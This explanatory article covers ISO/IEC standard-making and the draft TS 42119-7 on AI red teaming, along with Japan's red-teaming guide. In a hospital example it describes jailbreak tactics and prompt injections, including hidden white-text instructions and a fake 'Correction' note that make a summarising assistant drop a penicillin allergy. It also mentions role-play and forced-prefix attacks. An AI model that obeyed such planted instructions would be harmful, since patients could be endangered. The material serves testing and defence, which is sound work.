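# Voluntary AI standards and the ISO/IEC guidance on red-team testing

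## Voluntary standards, certification and AI red teaming

A voluntary standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by consensus and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Such standards set the size of A4 paper and allow nuts and bolts from different factories to fit together. An international committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. One of its projects covers AI red teaming, a structured attempt to find flaws and harmful behaviour in an AI system by deliberately attacking or misusing it.

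### Who writes standards

The best-known publisher of standards is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is a non-governmental body in Geneva, founded in 1947, with members from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page from a shop that sells standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and ANSI in the United States. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. The two organisations share a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42.

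Europe has three standards bodies: CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. According to ISO's glossary, standards with the prefix EN are mandatory for CEN members. The members are national standards bodies, which must adopt the European text as their national standard, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act.

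IEEE, an association of engineers, also develops standards, including Wi-Fi. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), unlike ISO and IEEE, is a government agency. Its staff write guidance, usually after public comment, and countries don't vote on it. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, like ISO documents.

SC 42 was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael William Diab as chair until the end of 2027. The committee writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, from medical equipment to railways. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published documents and 31 participating countries. By February 2024, there were 25 published documents and 39 participating countries, according to Diab's *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem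 Approach* (2024). In mid-2026, ISO's online catalogue listed 43 published documents and 49 under development.

### Kinds of document, and what "shall" means

Some documents in that catalogue are not standards in the strict sense. ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which differ in how settled the subject must be and how much agreement the committee needs. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) contains the rules, and its 2026 edition is the first to give both organisations one common set of procedures. The voters are mainly participating members (P-members), the national bodies that have promised to take an active part in a committee and vote on its drafts.

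| Document | When a committee uses it | Can it contain requirements? | Votes needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The subject is mature enough for full agreement | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or agreement on an International Standard has failed | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour |
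| Publicly Available Specification | The market needs something urgently | Yes | Simple majority of P-members' votes |
| Technical Report | The committee wants to publish information, such as a survey of current practice | No | Simple majority of P-members' votes |

The column on requirements depends on the difference between "shall" and "should" in ISO and IEC documents. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. If a text on testing says "the tester shall record every prompt", a laboratory that keeps no records fails to conform. If it says "should record", the same laboratory may still claim conformity. A Technical Report is not allowed to contain requirements or recommendations. A Technical Specification may contain both, so a buyer has to check its verbs to see how much it requires.

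ISO describes a Technical Specification as a document for immediate use and for collecting feedback, which may later become an International Standard. The committee must review a first edition within five years, as it must for a new International Standard. Two Technical Specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, provided neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. In mid-2026, 18 of SC 42's 49 open projects were Technical Specifications, including the one on red teaming.

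### From proposal to publication

Every ISO project has a four-digit code showing its progress. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, the two digits before the point give the stage, and the two after it give the position within that stage. The второй pair is 00 for registration, 20 for the start of the main work, 60 for its end, and a number in the nineties for the decision that follows. For example, a document at 60.60 has been published, and a project at 30.98 was dropped as a committee draft.

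An International Standard passes through these steps.

1. Proposal (stage 10). A national body, another committee or one of a few other eligible parties proposes a new project. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and at least five P-members who voted for it must also offer experts to do the work (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). A country that votes no has to give a reason, or its vote does not count.
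2. Working draft (stage 20). A working group of experts writes the text and keeps at it until the group agrees.
3. Committee draft (stage 30). The national bodies in the committee receive the draft and have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may send round further drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. Enquiry draft (stage 40). All national bodies in ISO and IEC, including those that do not sit on the committee, may vote during a 12-week ballot.
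5. Final draft (stage 50). If the enquiry ballot succeeds and the text needs no technical change, the committee can skip this stage. Otherwise the national bodies vote again, over six weeks, on a text that nobody may alter any more except to correct errors.
6. Publication (stage 60).

A Technical Specification follows a shorter route. It needs a proposal, a working draft and one eight-week ballot among the P-members; the committee draft is optional and there is no enquiry stage. In mid-2026 the red-teaming project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, was at stage 20.00, meaning that it was newly registered in the committee's programme. Experts write the working draft at this stage, before any ballot on the text.

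A committee can publish a Technical Specification despite a level of opposition that would probably block an International Standard. If all 39 of the P-members Diab counted in 2024 voted on the final draft of an International Standard, 27 for and 12 against, and no other country voted, the draft would have more than the 26 votes it needs for a two-thirds majority. It would still fail, because 31 per cent of the votes would be negative and the limit is a quarter. If 12 countries outside the committee's active membership also voted yes, the negative share would drop to 12 in 51, under 24 per cent, and the draft would pass. A draft Technical Specification with the same 27 to 12 split would pass without those extra votes.

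The vote total excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments, which matters in close votes.

The ISO or IEC central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of registration. An International Standard project can get one extension of up to 12 months.

### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, reached through a process that tries to take all views into account, with no "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. According to a note to the definition, consensus need not mean unanimity.

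ISO/IEC leave it to the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, whether opposition is "sustained" and whether those behind it are an "important part" of the interests concerned. If the chair and committee manager conclude that an objection lacks enough backing, they record it and the work goes on. If they find that the opposition is sustained, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. The objectors have no veto, though they can appeal. If doubt remains about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter. In formal ballots, only the vote count matters, not whether opposition is sustained.

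### Who sits in the room

Experts draft the standards and national bodies vote on them, under different rules. Each country has one vote. Participating members (P-members) must vote. One that fails to do so receives a reminder, and if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer. Observers can read committee documents, comment and attend meetings. Before voting, each national body has to settle its position, usually through a national committee on the same subject, and it is supposed to take account of all the relevant interests in its country.

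National bodies appoint the experts in the working groups, but the experts take part in a personal capacity. In November 2024 the leaders of SC 42's own working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. SC 42 also has a joint working group on testing with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee on software engineering, and both of the joint group's convenors were British at the time.

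Organisations that are not countries can take part in a third way, as liaisons. In the main category, they can comment on drafts and appoint experts but cannot vote. SC 42's liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD, IEEE and MLCommons, an association that produces AI benchmarks. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a narrower status that admits it only to a working group. Liaison organisations must be not-for-profit, so an AI company cannot become one, but its staff can take part through an industry association or as experts appointed by a national body. The general public has no comparable access before publication. SC 42's working documents require a login, and only registered experts may join a working group's drafting, apart from guests, whom the convenor can invite to at most two meetings.

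### Processes, products and test methods

Standards also differ in what they apply to, and confusion on this point causes a good deal of misunderstanding about AI standards in particular.

A process standard applies to the way an organisation works. The best-known kind is the management-system standard, which covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, is the management-system standard for AI. An organisation can meet it while selling a mediocre product, because it sets no level of performance for products.

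A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as how much impact a helmet must absorb. SC 42 has few of these, judging by the titles in its catalogue. A three-part draft on functional safety, which includes a part called "Requirements", may come closest.

A test-method standard describes how to measure something so that laboratories measuring the same object can compare their results. SC 42 has one on the performance of classification systems and several on the robustness of neural networks. Its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, had a published overview by mid-2026, and a part on verification and validation was close to publication. Part 7 of the series is the red-teaming project, and Part 8 covers the quality of systems that generate text from text prompts.

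A test method need not include a pass mark. A method for testing helmets, for example, can specify how a laboratory should drop the helmet, while someone else decides how hard an impact is acceptable.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

The helmet example also shows the difference between three activities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. Testing produces a measurement. When a factory makes a new bicycle helmet, a laboratory puts a metal head inside it, drops it onto an anvil and records the force with a sensor.

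Next the manufacturer takes the laboratory's report to a certification body, which compares the results with the standard, probably inspects the factory too, and issues a certificate. The French organisation AFNOR defines certification as written assurance from a third party that a product, service or system conforms to specific requirements. A manufacturer can declare its own conformity without asking anyone, but that isn't certification under this definition.

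Accreditation gives people a reason to trust a certifier. An accreditation body, normally one for each country, examines laboratories and certifiers and formally recognises them as competent. It does not examine the products they test or certify.

ISO publishes standards but does not certify or accredit, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* explains, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. Accreditation is optional. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certifiers of management systems follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but they can choose whether to have an accreditation body check that they do. Two certificates for the same standard can therefore reflect quite different amounts of scrutiny. Buyers can check whether a supplier's certificate is accredited by searching IAF CertSearch, a public database that lists only accredited certificates.

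Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international arrangement, so that a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. Two organisations ran this system, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, until a single body replaced them on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026).

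For AI, certification is developed mainly for management systems. Companies can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and SC 42 has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify them. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, whereas a red-team report covers one version of one system under the attacks the testers tried.

### AI red teaming

The term "red team" comes from Cold War war games, in which American planners assigned the Soviet side to a "red" team that tried to think like the enemy and expose flaws in the "blue" side's plans. Armed forces and intelligence services came to use the term for any group that deliberately attacks its own side's assumptions. From the 1970s, the US military had teams of specialists break into its own computers to find weaknesses before an enemy could exploit them. Companies took up the practice, and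 AI developers later borrowed the term.

Red teaming changed when it moved from computer networks to AI, because a language model (a system that produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another) fails differently from a network. For example, a tester might want to find out whether a chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website will help somebody take a dangerous overdose. If she asks directly, it will probably refuse. She can then claim to be a nurse, ask for a scene in a novel, or spread the request over ten innocent-looking messages. None of this takes programming skill, and a pharmacist or a crisis counsellor may well be better at it than a software engineer.

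Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once can work later against the same model. Because one attempt shows little, testers repeat an attack many times and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the behaviour they were trying to provoke. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, which is harder than confirming that an intruder got into a server. The judgement depends on who is asking and why, since the same words about drug doses may be useful to a hospital doctor and dangerous to a teenager in distress. Testers therefore often start from a risk scenario, a description of who could come to harm, how and in what setting, and design their attacks from that.

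Repairing a language model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can fix a vulnerability by changing the faulty lines of code. A language model has no such lines, so the developer trains it further or puts a filter around it. Either fix may block the exact attack reported but let a reworded one through, and may also make the chatbot refuse reasonable questions that it used to answer.

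AI red teaming is easy to confuse with penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. At a pharmacy with a chatbot, a penetration tester would target the server, the staff passwords and the prescription database, and might never talk to the chatbot. The two kinds of test overlap once the chatbot can act on other systems. For example, if a tester hides an instruction in an uploaded document and it makes the chatbot hand over another customer's prescription, the finding belongs to both.

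A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a set scoring rule. For the pharmacy, it might be 500 questions about medicines, identical for every chatbot, with a program that marks the answers. Its main advantage is that anyone can run it again next month or on a competitor's product and compare the scores. Unlike a benchmark, a red-team tester can change her plan in response to what she notices. If the chatbot gives careless answers when the user mixes two languages, she can spend the afternoon investigating that. She may find a problem that no list of questions would have covered, but another tester may miss it.

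## What the ISO/IEC draft on AI red teaming covers

ISO/IEC registered the red-teaming project, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. The joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7 is writing it. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German national standards body DIN, lists the group as Joint Working Group 2. AWI stands for approved work item, which means that the member countries have agreed to the project but have not yet voted on a text. DIN still listed it that way in late August 2026, and there was no public sign of a ballot by early December.

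Part 7 is at stage 20.00, but a draft exists. The evidence is a June 2026 account by Jeon, a researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in South Korea, who cites a 2026 draft. Part 8 of the same series is also at stage 20.00, and ISO/IEC note on its page that a working group has prepared a draft.

People outside the committee know this unpublished draft only through its official scope and Jeon's account. Jeon writes as an insider. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI proposed the red-teaming standard and serves as its editor. Jeon's account is therefore a good source for what the draft contained by June but a weaker one for its quality, and the group may have changed the text since.

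The history of Part 2, an overview of AI testing that the same two subcommittees prepared, suggests what steps remain for Part 7. ISO/IEC (2025) put the final draft of Part 2 to a vote of the members from 9 June to 4 August 2025 and published it that November. Part 2 took more than five years in all, according to ETRI, whose researcher Jeon first proposed it. Part 7 has less time, because the 36-month limit on ISO projects gives it until April 2028 to reach the approval stage.

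### The five items of the scope

The official scope describes Part 7 as "technology-agnostic guidance" on red-teaming assessments for all types of AI system, so the same text has to apply to a chatbot, a program that reads X-rays and a camera that counts cars. The scope then lists five items.

The draft begins with terms and definitions specific to AI red teaming. Their wording is not public, but it will matter to anyone who buys a red-team assessment, since one supplier may mean an afternoon of hostile prompts and another a month of attacks on the model, its training data and the servers. The nearest official wording is in the proposal for Part 8, where ISO/IEC describes red teaming as an adversarial and dynamic process in which people or models use their ingenuity to write prompts and probe a system for vulnerabilities, biases and potential misuse. Part 7 could not use that description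 unchanged, because some AI systems, such as a camera that counts cars, take no prompts.

The second item covers the identification of risks, applicability, objectives and attack vectors. An attack vector is the route by which an attack reaches the system, such as the chat window, an uploaded file or the data from which the model learned. Applicability means whether red teaming suits the case at all. An ordinary accuracy test may be enough for a program that sorts photographs of screws into two boxes. The order of the remaining decisions also matters, because a team that picks its attacks before settling on the risks tends to test whatever its tools do well.

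The third topic is the methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, "aligned with ISO/IEC 29119 processes as appropriate". ISO/IEC 29119 is a series of software testing standards. The words "as appropriate" let the drafters depart from it where attacking an AI system differs from ordinary testing.

The fourth item covers procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The fifth recommends ways to fit red teaming into an AI system's life cycle, from first design to retirement. A single round of red teaming before launch does not test the versions released later.

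The scope of Part 7 mentions guidance but not requirements, whereas the scopes of Parts 2 and 8 mention both. If the published text follows this scope, it will consist mostly of recommendations ("should"), with few or no requirements ("shall"). A company could then say that it had followed Part 7, and a customer would have few fixed criteria for checking that claim. The drafters could still add requirements.

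### Three phases and eight test processes

Jeon describes three phases of red teaming: preparing, attacking, and then reporting the results and sharing the lessons. The draft's scope ties this work to the 29119 series, which some professional testers campaigned against in 2014. Part 2 of that series (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) defines test processes that any organisation can use for any kind of software testing, whether manual or automated, scripted or unscripted.

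Of the eight processes, one operates across the whole organisation, three cover managing a test project, and four cover the testing itself. A draft of ISO/IEC 33063 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a model that assessors can use to rate how well an organisation carries out its testing, restates the purpose, outcomes and records of each process. The table below pairs red-teaming activities with the eight processes according to each process's purpose. Part 7 may pair them differently.

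| Phase | What the red team does | Process in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any project | Sets and revises the organisation's general rules on testing | Organizational test process |
| Prepare | Fixes the scope, lists risks and attack vectors, chooses testers, decides when testing will stop | Test strategy and planning |
| Prepare | Turns each risk scenario into attacks and writes down how the system should respond | Test design and implementation |
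| Prepare | Sets up a safe copy of the system and the data for it | Test environment and data management |
| Attack | Runs the attacks and logs each one | Test execution |
| Attack | Compares progress with the plan, adds new risks, approves the decision to stop | Test monitoring and control |
| Report and share lessons | Sorts the failures, reports those that need action, retests after a repair | Test incident reporting |
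| Report and share lessons | Writes the final report, stores attacks for reuse, records lessons, restores the test environment | Test completion |

29119-2 fits red teaming least well in test design. It has a tester write down the starting conditions, input and expected result for each case, then record a pass or a fail by comparing the actual result with the expected one. The expected result for a payroll program is a number, but for a chatbot under attack it is usually that the chatbot doesn't produce something, such as advice to take a dangerous dose, and confirming that takes judgement. A simple pass or fail is also a poor way to record an attack that works three times in ten, so the red team needs its own rule for such cases, for example that a single success counts as a failure of the system.

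A second difference is that ordinary tests are designed before they are run, while a red-team tester often invents the next attack after reading the last reply. The 29119 series allows for this because it supports unscripted testing. Working this way makes the execution log more important, since it is the only record of an attack that nobody wrote down beforehand.

The last phase also raises the question of who should receive the lessons. In the 29119 process, the test manager sends the completion report to the relevant stakeholders, normally people connected with the project. These may not include another company whose product uses the same model and has the same weakness.

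Aligning red teaming with 29119 would also allow assessors to rate it. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 33063, an assessor rates the processes separately for each level or type of testing. ISO/IEC give the example of a project with unit testing (of single pieces of code), system testing and reliability testing, which produces 25 ratings. Adding red teaming as another type would produce seven more. These ratings measure how completely an organisation carries out its processes, so a team could score well on all seven with unimaginative attacks if it planned, logged and reported them properly.

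### What Parts 2 and 3 supply

Part 7 doesn't have to explain testing from the beginning because Part 2 of the AI series already does. Part 2, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives requirements and guidance on applying the 29119 standards to AI systems. It is 34 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs. Some of its requirements are in 29119-2, on test processes, and 29119-3, on test documentation, so a company that wants to conform to Part 2 has to work with those standards as well.

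It starts from risk-based testing. Nobody can test everything, so the team first lists what could go wrong, judges how serious each risk is, and spends most of its effort on the most serious ones. Part 2 has a chapter on identifying risks in AI systems and an annex with an example of a risk assessment. A red team can use its list of risks to choose targets. For example, testers of a bank's chatbot should spend more time on whether it can reveal a customer's balance than on whether it can give the wrong opening hours.

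Part 2 also has a section on tests of data quality, which red teaming cannot replace because testers who attack a finished system see only its behaviour. Suppose a program that screens skin photographs does badly on dark skin. A red team may find the weakness by chance, but a check of the training data would show, before the model was trained, that few of the photographs came from dark-skinned patients.

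Coverage is the share of a defined list that the tests have exercised. In conventional software, the list may consist of the program's statements or branches, and a tool can count how many of them ran. Part 2 describes common coverage measures and some specialist ones for AI. Without a list, a red team can report only that it tried, say, 400 attacks, and a reader can't tell whether it missed half the system. With a list of 20 types of user request, it can report that it tested 15 of them, or 75 per cent. That percentage is only as useful as the list, which may omit the most dangerous type of request because nobody thought of it.

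Some testing does not involve running the system. Part 2 explains how to apply ISO/IEC 20246, a standard on reviews, to AI systems and their documentation. Reviews range from an author walking colleagues through a document to a formal inspection. They can be much cheaper than attacks. For example, a reviewer who reads the design of an office assistant may notice that it has access to every employee's salary, and the company can remove that access without waiting for a tester to extract a salary.

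Part 3 covers verification and validation analysis. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. A translation program may meet its specification in full and still be useless in a courtroom. The proposal for Part 8 refers to a document on the same subject numbered ISO/IEC 17847, apparently an earlier number for the same work. The proposal describes that document and Part 2 as high-level guidance that doesn't depend on the type of AI system.

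### An illustration: a hospital's summarising assistant

The following example illustrates how the phases and processes might work together. None of it is text from the draft.

A hospital plans to introduce an assistant that summarises the documents in a patient's file, such as referral letters, laboratory reports and discharge notes from other hospitals. Doctors will read the half-page summary before they see the patient. An outside company supplies the assistant, and the hospital connects it to its own records. The hospital already has a test policy, which is the record that belongs to the organizational test process. The policy requires red teaming for any AI system that clinical staff rely on, both before launch and after each major update.

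The test manager begins by meeting two doctors, a pharmacist, the privacy officer and an engineer from the supplier. They agree on three risk scenarios:

- A summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a doctor prescribes penicillin.
- Somebody hides an instruction in a letter from outside the hospital, and the assistant obeys it.
- A summary contains details from another patient's file.

They rank the first two highest because a patient could die. The manager then writes a test strategy and a test plan, which names the testers, allows two weeks, and assigns the pharmacist to judge whether an omission matters. Testing will stop when every attack has run ten times and every serious failure has been assigned to someone to deal with.

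Next the testers design the attacks. They list the 12 types of document the assistant will handle, which become the coverage items, and write 40 test cases. In one case, a referral letter mentions a penicillin allergy once, on its third page. Below the mention, the testers add in tiny white letters that the allergy is an error and should not appear. The expected result is a summary that includes the allergy. The case specifications record all this, and a traceability table links each case to its risk scenario. From the table, the privacy officer sees that only two of the 40 cases concern the mixing of patients' files, so the testers rewrite some of the others.

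To keep attacks away from real records, the hospital's technicians install a copy of the assistant and fill it with invented patients. On the first morning, a tester finds that the copy lacks a filter that the live system will have. The technicians log the defect and add the filter so that the team spends its two weeks testing the system doctors will use. They then issue one readiness report for the test environment and another for the data.

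The team runs each of the 40 cases ten times, for a total of 400 runs. The execution log records the assistant's version, the case, the time and the tester's name for every run, and the team stores each summary with its pass or fail result. The instruction hidden in white text fails in all ten of its runs. While reading the summaries, however, one tester notices that the assistant gives great weight to documents headed "Correction". She rewrites the hidden instruction as a correction from a pharmacist, and the allergy disappears from three summaries in ten. Because nobody had planned this attack, the test manager adds the new risk and 12 more cases to the plan, and explains in the status report why testing will take two days longer.

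Some results need a human decision. One summary contains the words "see allergies" but does not name the drug. The pharmacist counts it as a failure, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry won't look, and the testers log the reason so they can judge similar summaries the same way.

The team then records the correction attack in an incident report, with the circumstances, finder, time, description, severity, priority and current status. The supplier changes the assistant so that it treats documents from outside the hospital as less trustworthy. On the retest, the correction attack fails in all ten runs, but a reworded version that looks like a laboratory note succeeds in one run out of ten. The team updates the report and leaves it open.

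At the end, the manager writes a test completion report and sends it to the hospital's head of clinical safety for approval. The report shows that the team covered 11 of the 12 document types and missed handwritten notes because the assistant's test copy couldn't read them. The team stores its 52 test cases for the next update, resets the test copy and records its lessons, including that outside documents deserve more attention than they got in the plan. The hospital still has to decide whether to launch the assistant with one known attack that sometimes works. The 29119 processes provide the records for that decision but don't set a limit on how often an attack may succeed.

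### Part 8: systems that turn text into text

The hospital's assistant takes text and produces text, so it would also fall under the narrower Part 8, TS 42119-8. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, at the opening of a week-long SC 42 meeting it hosted for more than 250 experts. The project began before the announcement, since the draft of Part 2 that went to ballot in June 2025 already listed Part 8.

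According to the proposal, methods for assessing these systems are fragmented, and companies, including model developers, increasingly want a common approach. A standard would let them assess quality, which in this document includes safety, in consistent and reproducible ways, so that others can compare the results. The risks considered include made-up answers, toxic text and misinformation on a large scale, bias, and the disclosure of sensitive data.

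Singapore's approach combines benchmarking with prompt-based red teaming. According to the proposal, the two are complementary, and government AI safety institutes typically use both, as in their joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. Part 8 is also supposed to explain the strengths and limits of each, so that a company does not rely on one where it needs the other. For benchmarks, it will draw on ISO/IEC 23282, another SC 42 project, which covers the evaluation of systems that process human language. For red teaming, it will build on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

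The proposal excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct parts of that data. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly do their red teaming with prompts, which is a reasonable account of current practice. But if the hospital's supplier had trained its assistant on old patient files, a test under Part 8 need not include an attempt to recover those files from the model, although that might be the privacy officer's main concern. Part 7 might cover such attacks, since its scope includes attack vectors and all types of system.

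The proposal also sets no minimum number of prompts. It calls for a qualitative specification, which lays out what an assessment must cover and how to approach it, and leaves the quantities to the user. This is reasonable because the right number depends on the system and the risk, and a number that seems generous one year may look absurd a few years later, once programs write most of the attacks. But a company that tries 50 prompts and a company that tries 50,000 could both follow the document, and a reader told only that they did so would not know which had tested more. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of comparable results.

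### Three points in dispute

The Part 7 draft contains disagreements that affect what a buyer would get from a test that follows it. One is whether red teaming is meant to find flaws or to measure them. To find flaws, the tester should drop an attack as soon as it looks hopeless and pursue anything odd. This produces a list of weaknesses, such as the hospital's correction attack, that the supplier can start repairing. To measure flaws, the tester should choose the attacks in advance, repeat each one the same number of times and report a rate, such as three in ten, which the hospital can compare with the rate after the repair.

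The two purposes interfere with each other. A tester who follows hunches can still divide the successful attacks by the total, but the result depends on how soon she gave up on the failures. Sticking to the list avoids that problem but would have missed the heading "Correction". The hospital's team searched first, then turned its discovery into fixed cases and ran each one ten times. Part 8 similarly pairs red teaming with benchmarks, so Part 7 could leave most of the measuring to other documents, though it would then be less useful to a buyer who wants to compare two suppliers.

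Another dispute is whether red teams should attack the model, the whole system or both. Part 2 defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". The system is the model plus everything around it, including filters, the operating company's instructions, databases and the model's permissions. The argument for attacking the model is that many products may share it, so one good test serves them all. But people use the whole system, and much can go wrong in how its parts connect. Testing the supplier's bare model would not show, for example, that the hospital had given it access to the wrong files. A test of the whole system can also mislead, because a filter may hide a weakness that reappears when another customer uses the same model without the filter. Testing both would be best, but it costs more, and the supplier may refuse the hospital access to the model. Whichever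 option the drafters choose, a report needs to identify exactly what the team attacked, or readers may mistake a result for the model for a result for the product.

The remaining dispute concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with other software, such as sending messages or changing files. The official scope covers all types of AI system, including agents, but it is less clear whether general guidance is enough for them or whether they need their own. If the hospital's assistant could also order repeat prescriptions, the testers would need a mock pharmacy system as well as a mock patient file, and they would have to reset both after every run because one order could affect the next test. They would also have to check every action the assistant took, because it might refuse a dangerous order in its final message after already placing it.

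Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a program can check whether an order exists in the mock pharmacy, whereas the pharmacist had to decide whether "see allergies" was good enough. Part 8 will not settle how to test agents, because it covers only systems that answer text with text. If Part 7 has no specific guidance on agents, testers will have to use the general ISO/IEC/IEEE processes for setting up and restoring a test environment, which were written for all kinds of software.

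## Red-teaming guidance already in use

ISO/IEC has not yet published its red-teaming document, so testers use other documents. The governments of Japan, South Korea and the United States have issued guidance, and so have the security organisations OWASP, ETSI and CREST. Some of these documents describe how to run a test, while others classify attacks, set security requirements for AI products or cover what to do when a test goes wrong.

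### Japan's 15 steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps, with five for planning, five for the attacks, and five for reporting and repairs. It applies to systems built on large language models, whereas Part 7 of the ISO/IEC series has to suit every type of AI. The institute, a government body, wrote it for companies that develop or supply such systems, but buyers can use it too. The institute added practical detail in the March 2025 revision after trying red teaming on systems that look up documents before answering.

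In step 1, managers decide whether to set up a red team, using a written proposal that covers the purpose, threats, schedule and cost. Step 2 is to provide the money and people. If a company hires outsiders, the institute recommends a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. The contract can also settle who is liable if the test causes damage.

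In step 3, the testers plan the test. They collect diagrams of the system and find out where its language model comes from, because the model's source limits how they can test it. If the company rents access to a commercial model, they can normally do only black-box testing of the model, attacking it without knowing how it works inside. If the company has adapted an open-source model, they can also do white-box testing, in which they study the model's internal values and tailor their attacks to them. One product may need both, since its parts often come from different suppliers. The testers also list the system's plug-ins and what each has permission to do, because a plug-in with too many permissions can turn a bad answer into real damage.

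Red teams also have to choose whether to test the live system or a copy of it. Attacks on the live system may slow it down for customers, and if the system learns from what users type, it may also learn from the attacks. A copy avoids both problems, but the results may differ from those on the live system.

In step 4, the testers obtain accounts, access rights and logs. They may also ask the security staff to suspend some alarms that the attacks would keep setting off. This is risky because a real intruder might strike during the exercise. Step 5 therefore sets out whom to contact in an emergency and when to stop the test, and the institute warns teams to prepare for a real attack. If the testers find an urgent weakness, they should tell the people concerned at once rather than wait for the report.

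### Risk scenarios and attack scenarios

Steps 6 and 7 separate risk scenarios from attack scenarios, which a hurried team might treat as the same thing. A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, in which part of the system, and what harm would follow. An attack scenario is a plan for making it go wrong, including where the attacker gets in, which version of the system the testers attack, and which techniques they combine.

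In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's examples, an organisation's chatbot draws its answers from an internal database containing confidential information about members. The risk scenario is that the chatbot discloses one member's details to another. In the attack scenario, testers first check whether the database holds more information about members than it needs to. They then pose as a member and try to make the model disclose someone else's details. Finally, they check whether those details get past the filters on the model's output.

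The first part involves no attack, but it may lead to the simplest repair, deleting the data. The division also helps when an attack fails, because testers can tell whether the model refused or only the last filter stopped the answer.

Another reason for the split is that writing risk scenarios takes expertise from people who may know little about hacking. For a medical system, the institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and health lawyers. At a joint meeting, an attack specialist explains where the system looks weak. Data scientists and security staff then judge how feasible each attack is and how far the damage would spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business, from lost sales to lawsuits. The team chooses which risks to test based on how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. The attack specialist then designs the attacks, often several for one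 risk.

The scenarios have to address seven subjects: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. A team can spend little time on privacy if the system handles no personal information, but it has to check before ignoring the subject. The list goes well beyond computer security, since a chatbot can treat some users unfairly without anyone attacking it.

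Sometimes a team decides against an attack for ethical, legal or social reasons. The institute still wants the report to include such scenarios if they are high-risk. Otherwise a reader might assume the team had tested for a danger it had only discussed.

### Running the attacks and reporting them

Step 8 has three stages. Testers first try many known kinds of attack prompt on the model, whatever the scenarios are. They might tell it to play a role or to begin its answer with a particular phrase. This saves time because a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its instructions is useful in many scenarios. Automated tools can run large numbers of these prompts, but they often count failures as successes, so an expert has to check the results by hand.

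Next the testers work backwards from the damage. If the model's output controls another program, they decide which output would make that program do harm, then write a prompt to produce that output. In the last stage they run the whole sequence against the complete system and change their plans as they learn. They may also use AI agents to invent attacks. The agents can find routes that experts have missed, but they need careful instructions.

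The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to define a successful attack clearly and set the number of repetitions accordingly, but it doesn't specify a number. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails, because a red team has limited time and money.

Step 9 covers records. Testers should keep every log their automated tools can produce. When they work by hand, they should route their prompts through a program that captures all of them, and take screenshots of successful attacks. They can use these records to repeat an attack after a repair. Step 10, which is easy to forget, is to close the temporary accounts and switch the suspended defences back on.

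The last five steps cover reporting the findings and fixing the problems. The red team's report gives the date, the starting conditions, the route of entry and the scenarios. For each successful attack, it also includes the prompts and replies, why the attack counted as a success, and whether the people running the system noticed. The manager responsible for the system then writes a final report that includes the likely effect on the business. The company agrees on an improvement plan, carries it out, and tests again if necessary.

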